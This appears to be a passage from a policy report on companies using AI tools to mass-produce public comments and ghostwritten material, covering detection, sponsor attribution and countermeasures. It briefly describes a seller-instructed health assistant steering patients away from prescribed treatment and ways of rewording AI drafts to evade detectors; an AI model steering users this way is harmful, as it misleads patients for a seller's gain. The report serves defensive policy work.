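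Companies and states also use similar methods. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian campaign of October 2026 set up a "Social Research Center" and hired people in Latin America who seem to have done honest research without knowing who employed them. The Russian institute that OpenAI exposed in August claimed to have famous experts, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copied from elsewhere. Philip Morris did something similar with its "sound science" coalition. Investigators who can expose a government's false institute already have most of the skills needed to expose a company's, so adding companies to their work may cost less than starting a new programme.

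### Lawful corporate speech

Most of what companies tell governments is lawful, and some of it is useful. Even hidden sponsorship may be legal. In the 1950s American railroads paid a public relations firm to campaign against lorry companies, and the firm presented its material as the independent views of citizens and civic groups. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that antitrust law did not forbid this, however unethical it was.

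An AI company can set stricter rules than the law does because it decides whom to serve, but stricter rules risk making its staff judge opinions. If they blocked a manufacturer's argument that vaping helps smokers quit, they would be taking a side in a scientific dispute, and they might let a health charity's exaggerations through because they agreed with them. Stricter rules would also hinder ordinary work. OpenAI says a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translation or building a website, that could be innocent. Nearly everything a corporate affairs department asks a chatbot to do would fall into that zone.

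This objection is right about content. A misuse team should leave the truth test to regulators and journals, except in cases of plain fabrication, and apply only the tests for sponsor and speaker. The team would then accept a request for a forceful submission on the company's letterhead without reviewing its science, but refuse a request for 500 letters from nurses who do not exist, even if a charity made it. Philip Morris's tool falls between these cases because real customers pressed "send", so banning it outright would silence some people who meant what they sent.

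This category is narrow, which is a reason to give it a small share of the hours. I would have an AI company's misuse team start by devoting about one in ten of its influence investigations to companies, using searches designed to find them, such as searches for bulk requests for first-person letters about a named rule. If a year of such searches found nothing, the share should fall. A health ministry consulting on nicotine or sugar should put companies and their trade bodies first, because few foreign governments care much about the result. An election authority should put states first.

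## Detecting a campaign and naming its sponsor

A ministry that suspects a company of writing public comments submitted to it has to find out whether AI wrote the text, whether the named person sent it, and who paid. Each question needs a different method, and answering one does little to answer the others. A nurse may ask ChatGPT to tidy up a letter that is still sincere. In 2017, forgers submitted net neutrality comments under real people's names without using a language model. In the British vaping consultation of 2023, officials were sure that software had sent most of the responses, but nobody has found out who ran it.

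### Whether AI wrote the text

Pangram, the detector that the Dutch investigators used on the EU comments, is a machine-learning model. Its developers trained it on pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a language model, on the same subject and of about the same length, so that it would learn differences in style rather than topic. It scores a new text by how closely its style resembles the AI-written texts in those pairs. The score does not show which company's tool produced the text or whether the sender agrees with it.

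A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging a text that a person wrote, or it can miss one that AI wrote. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago measured both errors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), using almost 2,000 passages by people, from product reviews to novels, and AI-written counterparts. Of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram flagged no more than one in 200 of the human passages and still caught nearly all the AI text. By contrast, when Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven other detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers in 2023, the average false alarm rate was 61 per cent.

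The Chicago result may not apply to the EU comments, which people sent in many languages and sometimes perhaps through translation software. Language models have also changed since 2025. But an investigator can measure the detector's error rates on similar text. Almost all comments that citizens sent to EU consultations before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 were written by humans, so the share of them that the detector flags in each language is close to its false alarm rate for that language. The share that it flags among texts the investigator generates with the company's own tool is its catch rate.

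The main EU finding would hold even if Pangram had a fairly poor false alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human comments, twice the Chicago limit, it would have flagged about 650 of the 65,000 comments in the sample had people written them all. The investigators reported about 22,500. False alarms could explain that number only if Pangram wrongly flagged more than a third of human comments. But at 1 per cent, it would still wrongly flag about 425 of the roughly 42,500 people who wrote their own comments.

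At the same error rate, a much larger share of a detector's flags are wrong when AI text is rare. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 10,000 comments. A detector that catches 95 per cent of AI text flags 190 of them. If it also flags 1 per cent of the 9,800 human comments, that adds 98 false flags, so about a third of its 288 flags are wrong. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of AI text.

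| AI-written comments among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 48 | About 100 | 68% |
| 200 | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 3,500 (as in the EU sample) | 3,325 | 65 | 2% |

Detectors are much better at estimating how much of a large set of comments is AI text than at judging a single comment, so an official should not reject a comment only because a detector flagged it.

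An AI-text detector also misses a lot. A company's staff can write the letters by hand, and a sender can reword an AI draft until the score falls. If the campaign consists of ticked boxes, as the British one did, there is no text to check. The answers can still reveal a campaign. Bot Mutiny reports that 90,833 of the 90,835 flagged British responses listed social media as where the respondent had heard of the consultation, and real respondents would be very unlikely to agree so completely.

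### Whether the named person sent it

The obvious method is to ask the supposed senders, as Southern California's air quality district did with the gas appliance emails. Five people answered, and three of them said they knew nothing about the message.

Three denials in five answers is 60 per cent, which suggests about 12,000 forgeries among 20,000 emails. But five answers are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true shares reasonably consistent with this result, runs from roughly 15 to 95 per cent, or from 3,000 to 19,000 forged emails. If only 15 per cent were forgeries, five answers would still include three or more denials about once in 40 tries.

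Even that range implies too much certainty, because it assumes that the five were a random draw from all the senders. People who learn that someone has used their name have a good reason to reply, which would push the share of denials up, while invented people can't reply, which would push it down. Still, if the three remember correctly, at least three messages went out without the consent of the people named on them, which is enough to justify a proper survey.

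For that survey, the district would number every email and have a computer pick at random whom to contact, so that the choice doesn't depend on anger or convenience. It would contact people within weeks, while they still remember, and by post or telephone where it could find an address or number, because whoever forged an email may also control the address it came from.

Following up with people who don't answer matters more than the size of the sample. Suppose the district writes once to 400 people, 240 answer, and 144 of those deny sending anything. The forged share among the 400 would be 36 per cent if all the silent people were genuine senders and 76 per cent if none were. If the district instead picks only 200 people but telephones and visits until 180 have answered, and 108 deny it, the share of denials is again 60 per cent, but the possible range for the forged share is 54 to 64 per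 cent. Sampling error adds about 7 points at each end for 200 people and 5 points for 400, so the smaller survey is still clearly more precise.

The work of checking a random sample doesn't grow with the number of comments. Officials had to process 700,000 comments on a US air quality standard for fine particles (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). A random sample of 200 would be about as precise for those as for 20,000.

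Some genuine senders will deny sending an email because they have forgotten clicking a button. To measure how often this happens, the district could ask the same question of people who certainly took part, such as those who spoke at the board meeting and also sent an email. If 10 per cent of them denied sending one, a denial rate of 60 per cent in the main sample would mean that about 56 per cent of the emails were forgeries.

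The wording of the question also matters, as a case in Ireland shows. The health department there received 15,821 responses to a consultation on vaping rules that ran from November 2023 to January 2024. According to The Irish Times' *vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024), members of the public complained that a vaping company was offering customers online vouchers and shop discounts for making a submission. Some said shop staff had submitted the response for them and emailed them a copy, and that they had not known beforehand what they were responding to or which answers the staff would give.

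Some of those customers would have said yes if an official had asked whether they took part in the consultation. A better survey would show each person the text and ask separately whether they sent it, whether they read it first, where the words came from, and whether anyone offered them something for it. The Irish department could not have run this survey because it had collected no identifying information. It accepted respondents' word that they lived in Ireland and said it could not identify any response as fraudulent. It removed one response, at the request of the person concerned.

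Outsiders have even less evidence. In the British case, the researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the health department for all the responses, and the department refused because of the cost. They then asked only for the responses it had identified as bots. It refused again, saying that the Act's exemptions for national security and law enforcement covered the metadata and demographic details. After they narrowed the request to the answers alone, it released a summary table and a data file. Bot Mutiny reports that the department has not disclosed its detection methods, so nobody outside the department can check the count of 90,835.

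The department was probably right about the responses it caught. The UK government says it identified them "unambiguously", and responses that no person could have produced by filling in the form are hard to explain any other way. But it may have missed others. Maani told *The Guardian* that future campaigns may be harder to catch, and that nobody knows about the ones officials miss.

### Who paid

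Philip Morris International advertised its comment tool, so NOS and Pointer, which investigated the EU comments, knew who owned it before they read any comments. They only had to show how many comments came from the tool. Few investigators will have this advantage.

They did this by running automated tests, which NL Times describes, in which they gave the tool known answers to its questions and it produced texts. They could then look for patterns typical of the tool's writing in the published comments, and they linked 370 Dutch comments to it with high confidence.

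Matching of this kind depends on how common a habit is in the tool's output and how rare it is elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pair of arguments appears in 40 per cent of the tool's texts and in 1 per cent of other AI-written comments on the same rule. The pair is then 40 times as common in the tool's texts. If an analyst had thought beforehand that one AI-written comment in ten came from the tool, finding the pair in a comment would raise the odds that the tool wrote it from 1 to 9 to 40 to 9, a probability of about 82 per cent. If the comment also showed an unrelated habit that is ten times as common in the tool's texts, the probability would rise to about 98 per cent.

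A poor choice of "elsewhere" can invalidate the calculation. If the analyst compares the tool's texts with human letters, every AI-written comment will look like a match, including one from a vaper who asked ChatGPT for help. The right comparison is with AI-written comments from people who hold the same opinion but didn't use the tool. The analyst can generate similar comments by asking several chatbots for a letter against the rule.

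Matching also works only for tools the investigator has access to. The investigators judged about 560 Dutch comments to be fully AI-written. If all 370 confident matches were among them, about 190 came from somewhere else or were too altered to match. Some of those may have come from citizens using their own chatbots, or from a similar British American Tobacco tool, if the company had one, as Synhaeve and colleagues told the Dutch parliament. Anyone who learns of such a tool during a consultation should immediately save a few hundred of its texts, because the tool may go offline, as Philip Morris's has.

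Most campaigns don't include a QR code that leads to the sponsor, so investigators have to trace payments or search records. Charity accounts, lobbying registers and the payment reports that drug companies must file in the United States can show that a company paid an organisation or a doctor. These records seldom show what the payment was for, and may not name a company that paid through an agency.

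Public records requests reveal more, because they cover a company's emails to officials and to academics at public universities. *Behind Closed Doors* (Drago, Bigaignon and Alday, 2026) combined such requests with the EU's transparency registers to trace tobacco companies' lobbying. In one released email, Philip Morris International called the EU's actions abroad a "great help", according to The Examination's *EU officials acted to aid tobacco giant abroad, documents show*. This method works well for lobbying, where the company has to write to an official, but a company that sends comments under other people's names has no reason to write to one itself.

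Whistleblowers and lawsuits can expose a company's internal files, which no outside analysis can do. But a campaign that uses AI involves fewer people who could become whistleblowers, and lawsuits rarely reach small firms.

The routes also differ enormously in speed.

| Campaign | How the sponsor's part became public | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers' campaign of doubt, from December 1953 | A leak in 1994, then the settlements of 1998 | 40 years to the leak, 44 to the settlements |
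| Monsanto's part in a review of 2000 | Lawsuits | 17 years |
| Wyeth's ghostwritten articles, from 1997 | Lawsuits, after which a court unsealed the papers | About 12 years |
| Coca-Cola's energy balance network, 2014 | A newspaper report, then a records request | About a year for the report |
| Philip Morris's comment tool, 2026 | Its own posters and website | Weeks |
| Bots in the British consultation, 2023 | Nobody has identified a sponsor | Three years so far |

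A consultation usually closes within weeks or months, so of these routes only a public trace or a quick journalist is likely to help the deciding officials in time. The slower routes still matter for punishment and the historical record.

When no route produces a name, motive is not enough to infer one. Maani and Gilmore write that the British responses suggest a coordinated campaign and fit earlier evidence of the tobacco industry's mass submissions. They cite Britain's consultation on plain cigarette packaging as a precedent, where 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. But the Department of Health's 2013 summary of that consultation shows that about 238,000 of those came from campaigns in favour of plain packaging. Both sides use mass submissions, so volume can't identify the sponsor. Maani and Gilmore say that their information does not allow them to attribute the source, the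 intent or any commercial sponsorship. A threat modeller in the same position should write "unknown" in the sponsor column.

The British form might have yielded slightly more evidence if it had asked about links to the vaping industry as well as the tobacco industry, since nearly all the false responses were about disposable vapes. Software would have given a false answer or left the question blank, but a shop owner or a paid campaigner might have answered truthfully.

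### The person who willingly sends a company's text

All of these methods are weakest on a real customer who opens a company's tool, agrees with what it writes and presses "send". A detector correctly flags the comment as AI-written, but it would also flag a comment from someone who had used a chatbot on their own. The identity check confirms that the customer is a real person. The customer was not paid, so there is no payment record. Torbidoni quotes Philip Morris as saying that contributions "remain the user's own at every stage", and nothing in the comment itself can refute that.

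Suppose a ministry surveys 400 people who commented on a nicotine rule, and 398 confirm that they sent their comments. The ministry would reasonably report almost no forgery, yet 300 of the 398 might have used a manufacturer's tool. It would learn this only if it had asked where the words came from and people had answered frankly. If the company had emailed its customers a private link instead of putting up posters, journalists might never have seen the tool. If a customer rewrites the draft in their own words, a detector or matching program has nothing to find, though the words are then at least partly the customer's.

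Investigators can sometimes name the company that supplied such texts and estimate how many people used them. But they can't tell which customers meant every sentence and which never finished reading, so if they call all of them fake, they will be wrong about some.

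## Choosing countermeasures

Some countermeasures work even if nobody can tell whether a customer who submits a company's text means every sentence of it. A ministry can ask commenters where their words came from, or decide beforehand that the number of letters will not matter. Measures that depend on catching someone work better against forged comments and ghostwritten papers than against text that real customers submit.

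### AI developers

A developer that sells access to its model can attach conditions to the sale. For mass comments, the most useful condition would be to make any tool that drafts messages for people to send to a public body end each one with a sponsor line, such as "I wrote this with a tool from Philip Morris International". Users could delete the line, but most Dutch users of that company's tool seem to have sent its text unchanged. Honest campaigns would lose nothing, since a heart charity, for example, is happy to print its name. A ban on all lobbying with AI would be easier to enforce, but it would also stop the charity.

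The sponsor line is easy to add to a contract but harder to enforce, because the account may belong to an intermediary, such as the software firm CiviClick in the campaign against California's gas appliance rules. A developer could ask each customer that builds campaign tools to name the organisation paying for every campaign and the decision it wants to influence. To use invented numbers, if 300 customers built such tools and each check took four hours, the work would fill about two-thirds of one employee's year, which is a small job for a large AI company. A sponsor could still name a front group, but that would mean lying to a supplier in writing.

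None of this stops a company that runs an open model on its own computers. The rules would mostly affect firms that value convenience over secrecy, such as one that advertises its tool on posters.

Developers could also include commercial cases in their misuse reports, along with the number of searches they ran for them. If a developer ran 50 searches for bulk letters about health rules and found nothing, planners would have some evidence about the likelihood of all four threat models. The main risk to developers is legal. A contractor for the Russian government is unlikely to sue a developer that names it, but a listed company might, and it may also be the developer's customer. A developer could start by describing the industry and the method, and name the company only where account records show who paid.

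The usual remedy for the supplement assistant is a label, but the evidence that labels work is poor. In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, a label with a warning barely reduced the steering. Users should still know whose assistant they are using, but to protect patients, a developer has to limit what the assistant does. The developer could let a seller have the assistant recommend the seller's product, but not discourage a prescribed medicine or list side effects only for rival products.

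The developer would train its model to keep to these limits whatever the seller's instructions. It could check this in a few days by asking each assistant the same 200 health questions twice, with the brand names swapped the second time. Chance would seldom change the share of recommendations by more than about 10 points, so steering as strong as in the e-book experiment, about 41 points, would be obvious. Some models may already resist, as Anthropic's most advanced ones did in the Mount Sinai test, although nobody had instructed those models to sell anything. Sellers who dislike the limits can switch to a laxer model, so the measure works best if several large developers adopt it.

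### Public bodies

Weighing reasons instead of counting letters works even against a campaign that nobody detects. In the pouch manufacturer's case, a campaign that adds 2 percentage points to the chance of delay is worth $400,000. If the ministry announces at the start that totals will play no part in its decision, and keeps its word, the campaign might add only 0.2 points. It would then be worth $40,000, which is less than it would cost to run even if AI had cut that cost to $100,000. The ministry only has to add a paragraph to the consultation notice and hold firm when a journalist asks what percentage of people objected, though elected boards may find that difficult.

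American federal agencies already work roughly this way. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US federal rules and used language models to match them with the agencies' replies and final texts. When a comment matched a provision that the agency later modified, the agency had adopted the comment's wording about 11 per cent of the time. For provisions that were new in the final rule, the figure was 26 per cent. Shared wording does not prove that the comment caused the change, but it suggests that officials read comments for their content.

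The same team asked language models to comment on proposed rules. The models' comments were more general than people's and included fewer citations and less first-hand experience. Only 18 to 30 per cent of their feedback matched what real commenters had raised. Officials who judge letters by their reasons would therefore give generic AI letters little weight. But a company could feed the model its own research, or have it invent first-hand experience such as "Three of my patients went back to cigarettes", which is the kind of reason officials look for.

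A ministry needs a rule that someone contacts the person who made a first-hand claim before officials rely on it. The work this takes depends on how many claims could change the decision, perhaps a few dozen, and not on how many letters arrive. This rule is the best defence against letters from invented nurses and from patient organisations with invented members.

Grouping similar comments saves reading time. Spangher and colleagues first used software to reduce each comment to a short fingerprint of its word sequences and group comments with similar fingerprints, which finds copied letters. A language model then split representative comments into 13.6 million separate claims. When people checked a sample of the models' labels at each stage, they found 95 per cent correct. A ministry could use the claims to group letters that AI has worded differently, so that 9,000 letters making the same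 four points would take up a page of its analysis.

Agencies have good reason to want this help. Changing one number in the US standard for fine particles took three years and produced a 200-page preamble, according to Caputo, who argues that agencies should use AI to handle large numbers of comments and document how they tested it. The danger is that officials will treat a group of similar comments as one opinion. Thousands of vapers may honestly share the same four points, so grouping should affect how officials read the comments but not the weight they give each person's comment.

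The cheapest way to find people who willingly submit a company's text is to ask them. A consultation form could ask who invited the person to respond, which tool (if any) wrote the first draft, and whether anyone paid them or offered a discount. Some people will answer honestly, as did the 307 who declared tobacco industry links in the British consultation. A dishonest organiser can coach its customers to answer falsely, but a lie involving many people is hard to keep secret.

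The form should promise that a truthful answer about AI will not count against the comment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an official analysis of a bill on AI and public comment, notes that AI tools may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. It also describes Objector, a British service that finds grounds for objecting to a planning application and writes the letter. A couple in Kent built it after spending what they estimated was hundreds of hours fighting a plan near their home. The couple were taking part in a process that had been too hard for them, though many people would call their service a nuisance.

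Checking a random sample of senders is the best defence against forged names, if enough people answer. Southern California's air quality district contacted roughly 175 people and got five replies, according to Planning Magazine. At that rate, it would have to contact about 7,000 people to get 200 answers. Staff might need several weeks to telephone and visit a sample of 200 instead.

Campaigners built a search tool from the district's public records so that residents can look for comments filed in their own names, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*, a press release. The tool takes officials little work and may find victims whom a sample would miss. It cannot be used to estimate how often names were misused, because people who search are more likely to be suspicious already. It also lets people more easily look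 up what a neighbour told the government.

Identity checks on every commenter would be a mistake. A nurse who criticises her hospital may need an alias, and California's open meetings law for local bodies lets people comment under one, as the campaign group Oakland Privacy pointed out when it opposed the bill. A lighter check that only tests whether a human is filling in the form would probably have stopped the crude bots in the British consultation, but every customer of Philip Morris's tool would have passed it.

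None of these measures can force a sponsor to identify itself. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers asked California prosecutors to investigate the gas appliance campaign, and that Senator Ben Allen wanted to know "whose interests they were serving". The campaigners note in their press release that the parent company of Southern California Gas is a client of the consultant's firm, California Strategies. An investigator with legal powers could follow that lead, but it does not show that the gas company paid for the emails.

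### Journals

Journals are best placed to act against ghostwritten reviews and letters. Many ask authors about funding and AI use, but a professor who took no fee and used no AI could answer both questions truthfully and still hide a ghostwriter. Journals would do better to ask who wrote the first draft and who employed that person, which adds one line to a form. Some authors would lie, but a false answer gives an editor a clear reason to retract the paper.

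For studies that use public health surveys, an editor could ask why the authors chose those years and age groups, and require them to post the code that selected the data. A reviewer could then repeat the analysis on all the available years. This would catch a paper that found no link only because it used four years of data out of 20. For companies' own studies, *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* proposes requiring companies to register every study before it starts and share its data afterwards. Registration would make it harder to end an unwelcome study quietly, as the Sugar Research Foundation did with Project 259. Companies would object that shared data can expose trade secrets and patients' details, and the concern about patients is serious.

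The article also warns that disclosure alone does not remove funding bias. It favours paying for research through an independent agency that collects a fee from industry. Italy's medicines agency already funds drug research with a tax on pharmaceutical companies. A similar system for food or chemicals would be expensive to set up, and companies could still pay for their own studies.

Journals could retract papers much faster. The glyphosate review was retracted only eight years after Monsanto's email about ghostwriting became public. Publishers could search newly opened company files for their articles and post a notice on a suspect paper within weeks. The UCSF archive is free, and searching it might take a few days after each large release. An editor can act on hidden authorship without deciding whether glyphosate is safe. Quick notices matter more now that chatbots may repeat a paper's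 conclusion to people who never see the journal.

### Laws and treaties

Existing laws cover parts of the four threat models, but most of them deal with products, elections or machines and leave out who paid.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| National tobacco advertising bans | In force in many countries | Comment tools that praise tobacco products | Other products |
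| Article 5.3 of the WHO tobacco treaty | In force, but the US never ratified the treaty | Tobacco companies' influence on health policy | Other industries |
| US Federal Trade Commission rule on fake reviews | In force since October 2024 | Invented customers, and company-run review sites that claim independence | Comments to government |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Chatbots that pass as people; unmarked AI text | Who paid |
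| EU political advertising regulation | Applies since 10 October 2025 | Hidden sponsors of paid messages about laws and rules | The comment a citizen sends |
| California's bot law | In force since 2019 | Bots that pose as people to sell goods or win votes | Comments on rules |
| California's SB 1159 | Signed 30 September 2026 | AI that invents or impersonates a commenter | Real senders; forgery without AI; who paid |
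| US bill H.R. 9643 | Approved by a House committee in July 2026 | Automated comments; mass comments | Who paid |

Of these laws, only the tobacco advertising ban is known to have been applied to a company's AI comment tool. The Dutch ruling came nine weeks after the doctors complained, too late to affect the EU's call for evidence. Parliament had tried to move faster with Krul's motion, which asked the government to work with regulators to end the campaign. The National Committee Against Smoking points out that the same campaign ran in several countries and no single authority was responsible for it.

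Article 5.3 of the tobacco control treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Britain relied on the treaty in its smokefree consultation, and the French committee thinks the article also applies when a company uses citizens to carry its message. *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* proposes similar limits for other harmful industries and notes that a country can adopt them without waiting for a treaty. Such limits would go too far for medicines, because a regulator cannot judge a drug without talking to the company that tested it. Limits on food companies might also backfire by giving them more reason to send unsigned letters. Publishing a record of every meeting between officials and companies would be a safer first step.

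The EU's AI rules are more useful for identifying AI-generated text than for exposing its sponsors. Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 but kept the start date for Article 50, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Article 50 requires developers of generative systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it. Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Breaches can bring fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover, PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) reports.

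Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes a voluntary code under which developers put an invisible watermark in any text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words. Access to the detection tools may be limited to verified experts, including public authorities and researchers. A health ministry could therefore check long comments, but it would have to use each developer's tool until the tools work together, which should happen by February 2027 under the code. A watermark would show that a model wrote the text, but not whether a company or a citizen had asked for it. AI translations count as AI-generated text too, so a sincere comment translated from Polish could carry the mark.

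The Act's visible label is weaker still for this purpose. According to the European Commission, publishers of AI text on matters of public interest need one only if no human reviewed the text or took editorial control, so a ghostwritten review that a professor has read would not need a label. Orrick reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, an AI agent should disclose whom it acts for. This could reveal the owner of the supplement assistant if a shop's chatbot counts as an agent, but the guidelines are not binding.

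The EU's political advertising regulation is closer to what is needed, because it covers paid messages that aim to influence laws and regulations as well as elections. It requires these messages to carry a label naming their sponsor. Philip Morris's posters seem to fit the definition, though only a court could settle that. The label would go on the poster, which already names the company in small print, but not on the comment that reaches the Commission. Lawmakers could close this gap by extending the labelling requirement to text that an organisation supplies for others to send. Such requirements also have a drawback. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU rather than comply, so charities as well as companies lost a way to reach the public.

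American lawmakers have focused on the use of AI. SB 1159 bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The ban would cover the use of AI to invent a nurse, but not the comments that lead generators forged without AI in 2017. People may still use AI for their own comments at an ordinary volume. The law includes no specific penalty for breaking the ban. Agencies may use a verification tool to look for AI, but the tools that California requires from developers cover only audio, images and video, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them in June, so they would not work on a typed letter.

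The bill passed its final votes without opposition, but the First Amendment Coalition, a free speech group, objected with good reason that an agency could label a critic's records request as the work of an AI and ignore it. Reporters who use AI to send the same request to many agencies could suffer most, and such requests are one of the few ways to expose a hidden sponsor. The final text protects people's own use of AI, but officials still have to decide what volume is "ordinary".

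H.R. 9643 would require US federal agencies to check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each comment, and to publicly label mass comments. A House committee approved it by 24 votes to 19, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), and the House passed an earlier version in May 2024. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) defines a mass comment as one of many that are identical or "substantively identical". It is unclear whether 9,000 letters making the same four points in different words would qualify. That would depend largely on the guidance agencies receive.

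American free speech law limits these countermeasures. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not stop a bank from spending money to oppose a tax referendum. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. Courts would therefore strike down a ban on paid advocacy, and might also strike down a rule that every commenter give a name. A rule requiring disclosure by the organiser is more likely to survive. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the court upheld a law that made lobbyists reveal who paid them, and said Congress could require disclosure of pressure exerted through an "artificially stimulated letter campaign". The lobbying law that replaced it in 1995 does not require reports on campaigns that urge the public to write to officials.

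### Publishing internal papers and AI logs

The tobacco settlements show what forced publication can achieve. The documents in UCSF's archive have led to more than 1,000 scholarly articles, government reports and news stories, according to *Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease*. The article credits this research with helping to bring about smoke-free laws, bans on flavoured tobacco and Article 5.3. The archive's director co-wrote the article, and governments had other reasons to act, so it is uncertain how much the documents contributed. They are still the best evidence available of how corporate influence campaigns work.

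A court or a settlement could extend the remedy to AI by requiring the company to publish the instructions it gave a model, the names of the staff or contractors who wrote them, and the texts that the model produced for outsiders. For a comment tool, the instructions might fit on a page. In Philip Morris's case, they would show whether the company planned the added arguments. Even if one tool had produced all 22,500 of the AI-written texts that the Dutch investigators flagged, those outputs would take up less than 30 megabytes at 200 words each, whereas the cigarette makers had to supply 40 million pages.

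This remedy helps most with ghostwritten papers, because the drafts never leave the company. It also helps with the supplement assistant, whose instructions are the clearest proof of steering. It has two large weaknesses. It applies only to companies that lose or settle a lawsuit, so it will rarely reach a small seller. A court can also publish only the records that someone kept. Lawmakers could address the second weakness with a narrow requirement to keep the instructions and outputs of any tool that writes to public bodies on other people's behalf.

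Companies would rightly object that staff type careless things into chatbots. Someone may ask a model for the most outrageous version of a letter and then throw it away. Readers of the tobacco papers face the same problem with consultants' rejected ideas. Only a matching letter in a ministry's files shows that somebody used what the prompt asked for. Published logs should also leave out customers' names and health details, which matter much more in chat logs than in old memos.

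### A shortlist for a regulator

This order suits a health ministry that is about to consult on nicotine or sugar.

1. Announce that totals will not count, and answer the arguments in public.
2. Ask commenters who invited them, what wrote the first draft and whether anyone paid them.
3. Contact people whose first-hand claims could change the decision, then check a random sample of the rest.
4. Seek a law that makes anyone who supplies a letter-writing tool name the sponsor on each letter and file the tool's instructions with the ministry.

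Ignoring totals comes first because it makes a mass campaign less profitable even if nobody detects it, whichever model the company used. The questions come next because they cost almost nothing and a willing customer's answer may be the ministry's only clue. Checking people takes staff time, so it should follow the measures that reduce the need for it. The law comes last only because it takes longest. It would do more than the questions because it would put the duty on the company instead of the customer.

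A committee that decides which drugs to fund should start by contacting the people who submit comments to check that they are real, because a few invented patients can influence its decisions more than thousands of letters. Detection software should be lower on either list, because it is unreliable for single comments.

### A shortlist for an AI company

1. Stop sellers from using health assistants to discourage proven treatment, and test for it.
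2. Require a sponsor line in letters to public bodies, and ask who the final client is.
3. Search for bulk requests for first-person letters about a named rule.
4. Publish the commercial cases, including the number of searches that found nothing.

The health assistants come first because the AI company can monitor their conversations and a ministry cannot, even though mass comments probably do more expected harm overall. A patient who stops taking a blood pressure tablet may also suffer within months, while a ministry can still reject a bad letter. The sponsor line is next because it prevents the most common form of hidden advocacy without the company having to judge anyone's opinion. Searches follow because investigators need a clear rule before they can say that an account broke it. Publication depends on the searches, but the company should promise to publish before the first search, so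 that an awkward result about a large customer is harder to leave out.
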